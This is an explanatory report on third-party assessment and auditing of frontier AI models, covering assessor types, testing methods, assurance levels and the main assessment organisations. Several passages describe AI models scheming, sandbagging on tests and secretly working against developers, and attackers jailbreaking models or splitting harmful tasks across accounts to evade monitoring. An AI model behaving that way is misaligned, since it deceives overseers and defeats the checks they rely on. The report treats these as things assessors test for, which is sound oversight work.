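# Third-party assessment of frontier AI: assessors, methods and accreditation

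## What third-party assessment is and why the field is called nascent

In third-party assessment of frontier AI, an outside organisation examines a leading AI model or the safety practices of the company that trained it. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, together with the systems that run on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier while it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. The company that trains a model is its developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. The outside organisation is the assessor, though many writers prefer "evaluator" or "auditor". Assessors include METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, and the AI Security Institute, a British government body.

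Demand for third-party assessment has grown fast. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said they would work more with outsiders after a series of incidents in which AI systems behaved in ways their makers had not expected. Lawmakers want more assessment too. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, covers state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. The supply of assessment had looked limited a year earlier. In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, described the field as "relatively nascent". How much that description means depends on what a mature assessment field looks like, and other industries have long had them.

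### Kettles, laboratories and whoever checks the laboratories

A company that makes electric kettles tries out each new design in its own laboratory. It boils the kettle dry again and again and records whether the safety switch cuts the power. People who test products for a living call this a first-party check, because the maker checks its own work. A supermarket chain that wants to order fifty thousand kettles may buy a few and boil them dry as well. That is a second-party check: the chain did not make the kettle, but it has a buyer's interest in it. An independent laboratory that neither makes nor buys kettles carries out a third-party check. (The maker often pays the laboratory's bill all the same, a weak point that financial auditors know well.)

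People often confuse the terms for the different things the laboratory can do. An evaluation tests how a product behaves under set conditions, as when the laboratory boils the kettle dry and notes the temperature at which the switch trips. An audit checks against stated criteria and usually requires documents the public never sees. For example, an inspector might visit the factory with the written safety rules and go through the production records to check that every batch went through the switch test. Certification is a formal statement that the kettle meets a named standard, which the laboratory or a sister organisation may issue if the kettle passes.

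Accreditation establishes whether the laboratory itself is competent. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, examines the laboratory's staff, instruments and procedures and formally finds it competent to do a defined kind of test. Accreditation for testing kettle switches does not cover car brakes. The shopper can rely on the mark under the kettle even though she has probably never heard of the laboratory or UKAS. The whole chain gives her assurance, or justified confidence that a claim ("this kettle switches itself off") is true. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines the field's terms so that laboratories and regulators in different countries can use the same ones.

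Frontier AI has first-, second- and third-party assessment, but some arrangements don't fit neatly into these categories. Developers' own safety tests before release are first-party checks. A bank that tries out a model before signing a contract does a second-party check. METR and the AI Security Institute are third parties. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models for safety, and although each is outside the other, few people would call a company's assessment of its rival disinterested. Internal audit is also harder to place. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a unit that reports directly to the board, so that the managers whose work it reviews cannot easily influence it. It is still a first-party check because it belongs to the company, even if an outside firm does some or all of the work.

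The words for the activities also have AI versions. Giving a model a set of hacking tasks and counting how many it solves is an evaluation. Finding out whether the developer did what its published safety policy promised is an audit. Brundage and colleagues add "verification", by which they mean confirming one specific claim, for example how much computing power a training run used. They keep the phrase "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous outside work with deep and secure access to non-public information, and in that sense, they write, it did not yet exist at the end of 2025. (They also name a few early examples that come close, so the line is not a sharp one.)

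Certificates exist, but they mostly concern information security. Gomez and colleagues found that developers buy outside checks of particular abilities and safeguards, along with security certifications such as ISO and SOC 2. They found little evidence of outside assurance about how developers govern themselves or whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A press release that mentions an outside "assessment" could therefore refer to an afternoon of testing through the public website or to months spent reviewing the company's internal documents. The Center for Democracy and Technology deliberately uses "third-party AI assessment" to cover all these kinds of outside checks, and this report uses the term the same way.

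### Why anyone wants outsiders

Without outside assessors, the company that earns money from releasing a model also decides whether it is safe enough to release. Brundage and colleagues describe how this can affect a safety team, whose managers may want a narrower test or an early sign-off to meet a launch date. Honest insiders also miss problems, because people who have worked on a system together for months tend to share the same blind spots. A team of machine-learning researchers may also have no one who has handled a dangerous virus or broken into a company network.

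There is some evidence that outside testing helps. The AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. Nobody knows what share of the problems outside testers find, because a problem that everyone misses stays unknown until it does damage.

Other industries mostly learned the need for outside scrutiny only after serious failures. Brundage and colleagues point out that American law required approval of new drugs before sale only after a medicine called sulfanilamide had killed more than a hundred people in 1937. They read the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a case of too much self-certification, in which commercial pressure overrode safety and regulators deferred to the manufacturer.

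Developers have reasons not to publish everything and let anybody check it. Some of what they hold back is a trade secret, such as training methods or the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, and a target for theft). Other material would do harm if published. An exact account of how a tester got past a model's safeguards would show others how to do it again, and developers already withhold details of how they think a model might help someone build a chemical or biological weapon.

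Another limit of publication is that the public can test only the public product. A developer may reserve its strongest model for its own staff, or give selected customers a version with fewer guardrails. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, emphasises that outside assessors have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, whereas the risks depend on how developers use and govern the models internally.

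Financial auditors read a company's ledgers, keep them confidential, and publish an opinion that investors can use without seeing the ledgers. An AI assessor could do the same for a customer, an insurer or a government that cannot judge a model on its own. It could also pass on lessons between developers, which rival companies seldom share with each other.

All of this assumes that the assessor is good at the job and free to report bad news, but an outside assessor may be neither. Enron and Wirecard both had outside auditors, and Brundage and colleagues cite their collapses as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients for most of their income. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required employers to commission audits of AI hiring tools; its scope seems to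 have been too narrow to change what employers did.

The science of testing AI is also immature, and an assessor's independence does not fix a bad test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure test results mean much outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who works on AI evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluators still struggle to assess even the simplest kind of AI properly, and that each step from a single model towards many systems acting together adds more sources of error.

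### What the Frontier Model Forum found in August 2025

The phrase "relatively nascent" comes from *Third-Party Assessments*, a technical report the Frontier Model Forum published on 4 August 2025 about how its members use outside assessors. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year.

The Frontier Model Forum wrote that few organisations can do work that is rigorous, secure and suited to its purpose. A rigorous test of whether a model could help with a biological weapon needs people who know both biology and elicitation, which means using the right prompts, tools and computing budget to draw out a model's full ability. The Forum describes such people as rare and thinks they need their own training pathways. Security narrows the field further because some tests work best on a version of the model with part of its safety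 training left out, and a developer has good reason not to give that version to a small research group working on ordinary laptops. A university biology department may know the subject but lack the necessary security, while a security firm is likely to lack the biological knowledge.

The field also had no technical standards for evaluating frontier capabilities. In an invented example, two assessors test the same model's hacking skill. One allows a single attempt at each task and no tools, and reports a success rate of 20%. The other allows ten attempts and a full set of hacking software, and reports 60%. Neither has made a mistake, but a reader who sees only the percentages cannot tell whether the assessors disagree about the model or ran different tests. If the two figures were for different developers' models, the reader may draw the wrong conclusion about which is more dangerous. The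 Forum notes that small changes in the wording of a prompt can also shift the results, as can the way an assessor scores the answers. A kettle laboratory avoids most of these problems because a standard specifies the test conditions.

Its members did not even agree among themselves on what they wanted from outside assessors, or on how to go about it. And in closing, the Forum placed methods, qualification and accreditation standards, and frameworks for access "in early stages". It then named four areas that need development:

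- Assessor capabilities and standards. The field needs accreditation frameworks that identify qualified assessors, and training programmes that produce more of them.
- Assessment methods. Assessors should carry out, document and report their work in a standard way, with shared tests that they can apply to different models, so that results become comparable.
- Access and infrastructure. Developers and assessors need guidelines on how much access each kind of assessment calls for, secure places to test dangerous abilities, and enough computing power to do it thoroughly.
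- Coordination and funding. Somebody has to pay for assessments in a way that lasts, and the parties need rules for sharing findings without giving away commercial secrets.

These four areas depend on one another. An accreditation body cannot test an assessor's competence at a method that is still unsettled, and a developer may reasonably hesitate to give deep access to an assessor whose competence and security nobody has vouched for. Without access, assessors get little practice. This circular dependence, which the Forum does not spell out, helps explain why all four areas were immature at the same time.

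### How far to trust the diagnosis

The Frontier Model Forum has a stake in the matter because its members are the companies that assessors would examine. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* describes it as an "industry-supported non-profit", and only firms able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale can join. Its board members come from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum itself is small, with operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, but its members are some of the largest companies in the world. A developer that wanted to delay compulsory audits would benefit from the claim that hardly anyone can do them yet. The Forum never makes that argument, but its wording is cautious throughout. It says that outside assessment helps "in appropriate contexts" and that assessors should receive only the minimum information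 they need.

The Forum's report does not cover wider AI auditing or assessments of regulatory compliance, so it is little help to a reader who wants to know whether a developer broke the law or its own safety promises. This omission may make the field look better than it was, because other writers found outside scrutiny weakest in those areas. Brundage and colleagues, who surveyed the field as of December 2025, found many tests of what models can do but comparatively little examination of developers' risk management and safety culture.

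The Forum also insists that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" a developer's internal safety work and corporate governance. Brundage and colleagues largely agree, though they want far more scrutiny than the Forum asks for. This view seems right, because insiders know the system best and are there every day, unlike outside assessors. Unlike the Forum, Brundage and colleagues also say that auditing cannot replace outside regulation.

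The two accounts also largely agree on the facts. Brundage's co-authors include people from METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deceptive behaviour) and other organisations that do assessments or would like to see more of them, so their interests run roughly opposite to the developers'. They also found that standards were immature, and that developers and assessors typically work under one-off confidential contracts whose terms regulators and the public rarely see. They report that only a few developers took part, all voluntarily. Since both the people who would be audited and the people who would do the auditing describe the field as young, it probably was. However, neither group has much reason to call it mature, because assessors can also use the word "nascent" to argue for the money they need to grow.

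In its August 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum acknowledged that other industries have long-established standards and scholarship on testing and accreditation. It did not attempt a formal comparison, but said it planned a further publication to map its own terms onto theirs. That publication does not seem to have appeared. As of 10 September 2026, the Forum's *Publications* page showed eight issue briefs, technical reports and research updates since the report, on subjects from nuclear security to AI agents, and none of them is the mapping. The closest by title is a September 2025 comment on an outline for a testing standard from NIST, the American standards agency.

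The Frontier Model Forum counts as third-party work some arrangements that a kettle-testing laboratory would classify differently, such as an outside expert helping a developer design tests for its own internal use. In one passage, it even allows "internal assessors" to do the open-ended kind of assessment if they are independent enough of the team that ran the original tests. In the older vocabulary, those assessors are first parties. If a law required "third-party assessment" without defining it, a developer could claim that either arrangement complied.

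### Five questions about maturity

A mature field would have good answers to five questions. Four of them cover work that the Forum lists as unfinished. The fifth is about independence, which the Forum's list mentions only in a phrase about funding. Most of the pressure to address independence has come from assessors.

1. Are there enough competent assessors? A developer whose model is close to a dangerous threshold in biology, say, ought to be able to choose between several organisations with the right people and adequate security. Numbers alone will not do: Brundage and colleagues want the supply of auditors to grow rapidly and worry in the same breath about quality.

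2. Are they independent? More than a hundred researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from an industry group of assessors. They ask that no frontier developer own or govern an organisation that places assessors inside such companies, that the organisation have no other significant business with them, and that its pay never depend on what it finds. People tend to write down minimum conditions when they cannot take them for granted.

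3. Do they see enough? At the end of 2025 most assessors had the same access as any ordinary user, according to Brundage and colleagues, and only a select few got in earlier or deeper. The answer has to be relative to the claim. Public access may be plenty for showing that a chatbot gives bad medical advice, and it is no use for finding out what a model does inside the company.

4. Do their methods agree? Two competent assessors with the same model and the same question should reach roughly the same result, or be able to say why they did not. In autumn 2026 the Forum released a scheme for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, whether different assessors arrive at similar ratings is still something to be found out by further testing.

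5. Does anyone check them? "Who audits the AI auditors?" is the question above Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece in *Fortune* on the voluntary safety accord that developers had signed at the White House. Avani Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she would gain if the answer were accreditation. Brundage and colleagues, who sell no such thing as a group, would have private auditors do most of the work while governments set minimum requirements for competence and independence, accredit or supervise the auditors, and penalise negligent audits.

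## Choosing the kind and depth of assessment

Whoever commissions an assessment must first decide what it should establish. Suppose a developer about to release a model claims that it gives no meaningful help to anyone trying to make a biological weapon. The company's biologists wrote 200 questions about laboratory work at which they expect an amateur to fail. The model got 52% right, below the 60% that the company's safety policy treats as dangerous. An outsider could check whether the score is correct, whether the questions measure the danger, whether the score supports the claim, or whether someone using other methods could get the model to perform better. A favourable finding on one of these points doesn't settle the others.

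The commissioner should also get the developer to say what it means by "no meaningful help". It can mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or that the model has the knowledge but its safeguards stop users from getting at it. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers' own risk work in two corresponding stages. Staff first test whether the model can do something dangerous. If it can, they add safeguards and test those. The difference matters if someone steals the model, because a thief could strip the safeguards from a model that has the knowledge but would gain little from one that lacks it.

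Assessments can also cover subjects other than biological weapons. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. They judge that developers' own policies fully cover only theft and tampering. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) describes a related complaint from the Center for Democracy and Technology, that industry proposals for outside assessment mostly concern catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights. An assessment commissioned with the industry's usual scope would have the same gaps.

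### Checking the developer's own tests

The Frontier Model Forum sorts the work of outside assessors into three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. Confirmation means checking the tests the developer has already run and the conclusions it drew from them. An assessor can do this by replication, methodology review or holistic review.

In replication, assessors run the developer's test again with the same prompts and scoring. They usually repeat only results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold, such as a score of 52% when the threshold is 60%. They need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts, the scoring rules and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary. The Forum concedes that this is often hard to arrange, partly because developers regard some of the material as secret.

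Replication is good at finding ordinary mistakes, such as a scoring program that rejects correct answers in an unexpected form, or a score that jumps from 52% to 63% when somebody rewords the instructions. Since a model can answer the same question differently each time, a second run will rarely give exactly 52%, so it helps if the two sides agree beforehand how big a gap counts as a disagreement. But carefully repeating a flawed test will reproduce its flawed result. After a successful replication, a reader can rely on the claim that this model scores about 52% on these questions, but not yet on a conclusion about weapons.

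A methodology review examines the questions themselves. The assessor reads the test's design, the reasons behind it and the scoring rules, and judges whether a high score would mean that the model can help someone do harm. The 200 questions might mostly reward general knowledge of microbiology. They may test facts one at a time without requiring the model to plan a long piece of work, or be designed around a user with no training when a graduate student is the more likely danger. The assessor also checks the statistics. If the 200 questions are a sample of all those the biologists might have asked, the margin of error is about plus or minus seven percentage points. The model's score on the full range could then be as high as 59%, only just below the threshold.

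The reviewer has to know both biology and the science of testing, and is most useful while the developer can still change the test. Because the reviewer runs nothing, a bug in the scoring program will go unnoticed. A reader of a favourable review can rely on the test as a fair measure of the danger, provided the developer ran it properly.

Holistic review also examines the argument that leads from the results to the decision to release. Some developers write that argument down as a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The assessor checks each claim, the evidence for it, and the assumptions that connect them. For example, the assessor might ask where the 60% line came from, and whether it still makes sense if the user has web search or a friend with a biology degree. The Forum lists some typical faults: developers treat a lack of evidence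 for danger as evidence of safety, pick the results that suit them, argue in circles, or assume that attackers won't try simple tricks.

To do this well, the assessor needs more documents than for the other two procedures, including the thresholds and criteria behind the decision. Even a complete set describes how the developer meant the system to work, which may not be how it works under stress or three months later. Good reviewers may also disagree about the same argument. If the assessor finds the argument sound, the reader can rely on its conclusion as long as the developer has described its tests and safeguards truthfully.

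All three procedures start from the tests the developer thought to run. If the company's biologists overlooked a way the model could help, an assessor who only reruns their questions will miss it too, and a reviewer of the design or the argument may well miss it.

### Testing by other methods

Robustness assessments are meant to fill that gap by having the assessor use methods the developer did not. In open-ended assessment, the assessor also chooses the methods. METR, for example, has its own tasks for measuring how well a model works autonomously, and Apollo Research looks for signs of scheming, in which a model hides what it is trying to do. For the biological claim, an assessor might give some volunteers the model and others only the internet, set both groups a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty, and compare how far they get.

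Open-ended assessment takes more time and much more skill than rerunning existing tests. The assessor needs a version of the model representative of the one being released, and possibly another with little safety training, so that refusals do not hide what the model knows. Open-ended work can find dangers that nobody at the company had considered. It can also make findings more believable when two groups reach the same result by different methods.

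A tester who finds nothing may not have tried hard enough. Brundage and colleagues point out that the worst behaviour found in an evaluation is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do. A reader can rely on a statement such as "competent people with these tools and this much time got no meaningful help", but should want to know who the people were and how much time they had.

Adversarial testing probes a model's safeguards by attacking them. Testers try jailbreaks, keep pressing over a long conversation, or rephrase a refused request until the model complies. They need the safeguards switched on, a list of weaknesses the developer knows about, and a clear statement of what the model should refuse. According to the Forum, such testing shows that safety training often changes a model only superficially and leaves the harmful ability accessible.

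A successful attack proves that the safeguards have a hole, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that they have none. Some of the most dangerous methods may appear only after release, when far more people are trying. Special arrangements for testers can also make the results misleading. For example, an attacker might split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts, which the developer tries to detect by monitoring for such patterns. A tester whose account the developer has exempted from monitoring can't find out whether that defence works.

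Whether to test the model with or without its safeguards depends on what the developer claims. If the developer claims that the model lacks dangerous knowledge, the assessor should test a version without safeguards. If the developer claims that the safeguards hold, the assessor should attack the version that the public will get. A failed attack on the public version would not show that the model lacks the knowledge, though a company could easily present it that way.

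The Forum suggests that a few targeted checks of the developer's work may be enough for a model far below any danger threshold, and that a model near or over a threshold may need robustness testing as well. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it relies on the developer's own test to measure how close the model is to a threshold. If that test is too easy to pass, the model will look safe and get the lightest check. A short methodology review for every model, whatever its score, would reduce that risk with fairly little extra work.

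### Help that is not a check

In supplementation, outsiders add to the developer's own testing. The company may lack a specialist, or have more tests to run before a launch than its staff can manage. For example, a virologist might write the 200 questions, or tell the team that half of its draft questions ask for things anybody can look up. She needs a clear brief, enough knowledge of the system and good contact with the staff. She can point out dangers that a machine-learning researcher would not recognise. But she does not judge the developer's claim, and the Forum describes such work as "less about evaluating claims" than about designing custom tests or providing extra capacity.

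She arguably still counts as an independent assessor. Her knowledge comes from outside, she has a reputation to protect, and her help probably improves the test. Close cooperation with the client doesn't rule her out. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks and then work with them to fix the weaknesses, a practice Brundage and colleagues recommend as an example for AI.

In supplementation, outside experts contribute to the developer's own testing. A virologist may write test questions, but the developer's team runs them, scores the answers, decides what score counts as dangerous and chooses what to publish. A penetration tester, by contrast, reports what he managed to break into. The experts' involvement gives readers a reason to think better of the test, but no outsider has told them that the model passed. Supplementation should therefore not count as independent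 assessment, however useful it is to the developer, and a law that requires third-party assessment should not accept it as meeting that requirement.

It would be worse if the virologist came back a year later to confirm that the test was sound. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, did so much consulting for the company that it audited work it had helped to design. Enron paid it about $27 million for consulting and $25 million for the audit. Brundage and colleagues cite the case and want strict boundaries between assurance and other services. A developer can still buy both, but should do so from different people.

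### Four levels of depth

Readers can learn little from a procedure's name about how thoroughly the assessor carried it out. Auditors in other industries therefore state whether they give "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a similar scale for frontier AI, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

The levels differ partly in how much of the model the auditors may see. With black-box access they can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the inside, such as the probabilities that the model gives to possible next words. White-box access covers everything, including the weights. (The borders are a little soft: Brundage and colleagues list the model's written-out reasoning, or chain of thought, under the mostly black-box AAL-1 and elsewhere as an example of grey-box access.)

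| Level | Scope and duration | What auditors see | Deception it could withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | One system; a few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; chain of thought; a small number of internal documents | None; auditors take the company's statements largely at face value |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | One or more systems and some wider company practices; months at least | Grey-box access; samples of training logs and data; safety documents; incident records; staff in several departments | Cherry-picked results, but no determined effort to conceal |
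| AAL-3, high assurance | All company activities; several years | White-box access to all models; training data; records of computing use; any decision or process the auditors ask about | Most concealment, unless someone corrupts the monitoring or several parties collude |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | All company activities, continuously | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware samples and facilities at short notice | Deliberate deception by well-funded and determined people, except by entirely new methods |

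The assurance level indicates how confident readers can be in an audit's findings, not how safe the model is. An AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor.

At AAL-1, the auditors of the biological claim would run their own private tests on several versions of the model, try some attacks, read the documents they were given and talk to key staff. The reader could rely on a sentence like "in three weeks, with this access, we found no sign of meaningful help". The auditors would probably notice if the company had no biological safeguards, but they would probably miss an ability that takes great skill to draw out, and they could not tell whether the developer had held back a stronger version.

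AAL-2 auditors would repeat some of the company's own biology tests to find out whether the 52% score came from a typical run or the lowest of six. They would remove every safeguard and look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. They would also compare the audited model with the one on sale, and use records and interviews to check whether staff followed the release rules. The reader could then rely on the score, the identity of the model and the way the company made this decision. But the auditors would still be assuming that the parts they sampled were typical and that nobody was actively deceiving them.

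With AAL-3 access, the claim could extend to models that the company never released. Auditors would follow training runs and release decisions as they happened, and compare the company's records of computing use with the models it had declared. A large hidden training run would show up as computing use that the declared models didn't account for. If the company changed a model in an important way, the audit's conclusion would automatically stop being valid until someone reassessed it. Readers could rely on the finding that none of the company's major models gives meaningful help, unless the company had corrupted the monitoring.

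AAL-4 is for readers who think the company, or the government behind it, would cheat if it could. Several audit teams with no shared dependencies would inspect sites without warning, test hardware for tampering and reward employees who report hidden computers. Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea from arms control and think the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with a safety agreement. A reader could then rely on the biological claim even for small secret models. AAL-4 still could not rule out a completely new trick or an unknown flaw in the cryptography.

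The scale is very good at showing how far auditors depend on the company's word, but less useful for judging whether the test results are meaningful. Auditors at AAL-4 could be almost certain that a developer had hidden nothing and still be wrong about what a score of 52% implies for a real laboratory. Deeper access helps, for instance by making sandbagging easier to detect, but inspection cannot establish where the threshold for danger should be. Whoever commissions an assessment therefore has to choose its kind and its depth separately.

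### Where practice stands, and what deeper audits would cost

Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits at that level. Fortune (2026) likened AAL-1 to the outside evaluations that AI laboratories already use, which is true only of the best ones, since most assessors cannot see the model's chain of thought or turn off its safety filters. Under some standards in other fields, even AAL-1 would not count as an audit.

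They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a "near-term goal" for the most advanced developers. They suggest one possible definition of that group: companies that had, within the past year, a system no more than three months behind the best. They set no deadline, and they estimate only when each level could become possible, not when developers will agree to such an audit. AAL-2 could be possible in early to mid-2026 if developers and auditors invested in standard methods and better protection of trade secrets. AAL-3 could follow perhaps in early 2027 and AAL-4 perhaps in late 2027, but they call these two dates uncertain and make both depend on large investments starting soon.

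Their cost estimates are also rough: about $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for an AAL-2 audit, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. Time may be a harder problem than cost. An AAL-2 audit takes months, and they warn that a true conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They would deal with this by stating the conditions under which a finding holds and automatically monitoring the fastest-changing parts of the system. Until such monitoring is common, a shallow audit of the model now on sale may be more useful to a customer than a deep audit of an earlier one.

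If the developer chooses the level, it has an obvious reason to choose a low one. *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, by the policy researcher Keller Scholl, argues that auditors who compete for customers will put speed and cost ahead of safety. Scholl compares them with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crash. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and when an analyst refused to give a top rating, the bank went to a competitor that was more willing.

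Scholl is criticizing a particular plan for government-licensed auditors, but his warning also applies here. A published level would at least show when an audit was shallow, which most current reports do not. It would not help if customers read "AAL-1" as a seal of approval, or if a lenient auditor claimed AAL-2 for work that did not deserve it. The better remedy is for somebody else to set the minimum. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California's governor has asked a group of experts to say by November 2026 whether the state should set standards for an adequate AI audit.

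### What the best assessments still lack

Brundage and colleagues claim that even the best third-party assessments of AI lack features that are standard in older industries. Their main example is independent auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. To their knowledge, assessors of frontier models rarely if ever see training data or even basic documents about how the developer trained and deployed the model. Assessors seldom have more than a few weeks and sometimes have only days, whereas certification in aviation and nuclear power takes months. They also have a fraction of the developer's staff and computing power. Their findings cover the system only as it was when they assessed it, and the developer may change it the next day without telling them.

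Most contracts are confidential, so deeper work may exist that outsiders have not heard of. The comparison also makes other industries look better than their record justifies. Brundage and colleagues say that financial audits are poor at detecting deliberate fraud, and that Boeing itself had come to certify 96% of the 737 MAX's parts. An industry can have all the right features on paper and still fail. But the claim holds up, at least for the end of 2025, because many AI assessors are in roughly the position of a financial auditor who is not allowed to see the ledgers and so cannot give an opinion at all.

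### One model or the whole company

In the most ambitious part of their proposal, Brundage and colleagues say they think auditors should focus on the company as a whole, because a correct finding about one model can lead to a wrong conclusion about its developer. They call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen, all of which could affect the biological claim.

- The auditors may look at the wrong model. The public model might score 52% while another, which the company has trained further for a drug maker, scores 75%.
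- The system may change after the audit. The developer may add web search or loosen a filter, and the model can then give more help even though its weights are the same.
- Safe parts may combine into an unsafe whole. The model may refuse to plan a dangerous project but answer each of its steps as a separate, harmless-looking question.
- The security may be strong in one place and weak in another. A company may guard its public service well and its model weights badly, so that a thief can run a copy without any safeguards. Thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

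To assess risk accurately, lead auditors would need to examine three things together: the models and the software around them, the computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions. Records of hardware use can reveal an undisclosed large training run. Knowing who wrote a safety document and what they stood to gain from it helps an auditor judge how far to trust it. Examining all three areas can also benefit the developer, since a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk if strong controls are in place.

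However, auditing the whole company costs more, and it could easily turn into a review of committees and paperwork that never examines the model. Brundage and colleagues know of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture, so there is little experience to build on. Auditors also have few rules to audit against, because existing laws mostly require developers to have a safety policy and set few standards for how good it must be. Anka Reuel, a co-author of the paper, warned NPR about errors in wider evaluations, and her warning applies here too.

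Some of these drawbacks would shrink with practice, and ignoring the four errors would not make them go away. The argument for assessing whole companies is therefore convincing when the developer makes a claim about itself, such as "we keep dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands", but less convincing for a narrow claim. To find out whether one model knows enough biology to be dangerous, a commissioner should pay for a hard test of that model, not for interviews about safety culture. Brundage and colleagues allow for this by accepting audits of single components, as long as the auditors say how their conclusions relate to the company as a whole.

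Another reason to look beyond the model is that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools to back them up, according to Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in Broadband Breakfast. A model test can show that the biology score is really 63%, but only an assessment of the company can show who has the power to stop the release and whether that person did so the last time a score crossed the threshold.

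## Finding qualified assessors

Few people are able to carry out an assessment. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that America has too few skilled people for the strictest oversight its lawmakers now propose. She quotes Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas whose courses teach some of the skills an assessor needs: "The AI universe is a very small one."

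OpenAI's choices give an idea of how small the pool of qualified assessors is. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), which collects developers' answers to the non-profit's questions about safety, OpenAI named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that assessors would work inside the company, and it chose Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The two lists cover different kinds of work, but METR and Apollo are on both.

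### The main assessors

Developers mostly turn to a small group of non-profits, companies and government institutes, and most of these specialise.

| Assessor | Kind of organisation | Speciality |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Non-profit | What models can do without human help, and whether developers could lose control of them |
| Apollo Research | Research organisation that also sells monitoring software | Scheming |
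| Transluce | Non-profit | How models behave, and gaps in developers' own tests of behaviour |
| SecureBio | Non-profit | Biological risks |
| Irregular | Company | Hacking and the security of AI systems |
| Goodfire | Company | Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model |
| Vals AI | Company | How well models do tasks from particular industries |
| Faculty | Part of Accenture, a large consultancy | Safeguards, and whether models act in line with human values |
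| AI Security Institute | British government | A range of serious risks, including biology and hacking |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | US government | Risks to national security, including biology and hacking |

Only some of the assessors in the table suit any one job. A developer that claims its model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons would probably turn to SecureBio or a government institute, though institutes decide which models to test, so the developer can't simply hire one. Vals AI's tests have little to do with weapons, but they might help a law firm choose a model.

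Even organisations with similar skills may do different jobs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each of the four assessors will do at OpenAI. Apollo will look into whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether existing safeguards would detect this. METR will run separate assessments of alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training to help find and fix faults, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Its work therefore seems closer to supplementation than to an independent check, although it also plans to publish its findings.

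Assessors' experience is also concentrated on a few developers. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists 16 entries for models or pairs of models between August 2024 and July 2026. Twelve concern OpenAI, three Anthropic and one Meta. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment in one of the Anthropic cases. METR lists eight reviews, model evaluations and monitoring tests between March and early November 2026, six about Anthropic and two about OpenAI. It also studied internal models at Google and Meta for a wider report on risk. Other developers would have a harder time finding an assessor who already knew their systems, and the work would probably take longer.

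### Staff and money

METR has published more about its finances than most assessors. On 14 August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Its contributions for the whole of 2024 were $13.6 million, according to CNBC (2026), citing METR's latest tax filing. The comparison probably exaggerates the growth, because donors may spread a commitment over several years. The new commitments are also nearly five times the $15 million that METR had said it could put to good use in 2026. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) gave a figure of about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work.

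METR's staff has not grown to match. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR had around 35 employees when Business Insider interviewed its chief executive, Beth Barnes, some time before the August announcement. In October, CNBC reported that METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff, based on METR's website. Some of them work in operations or policy and don't test models.

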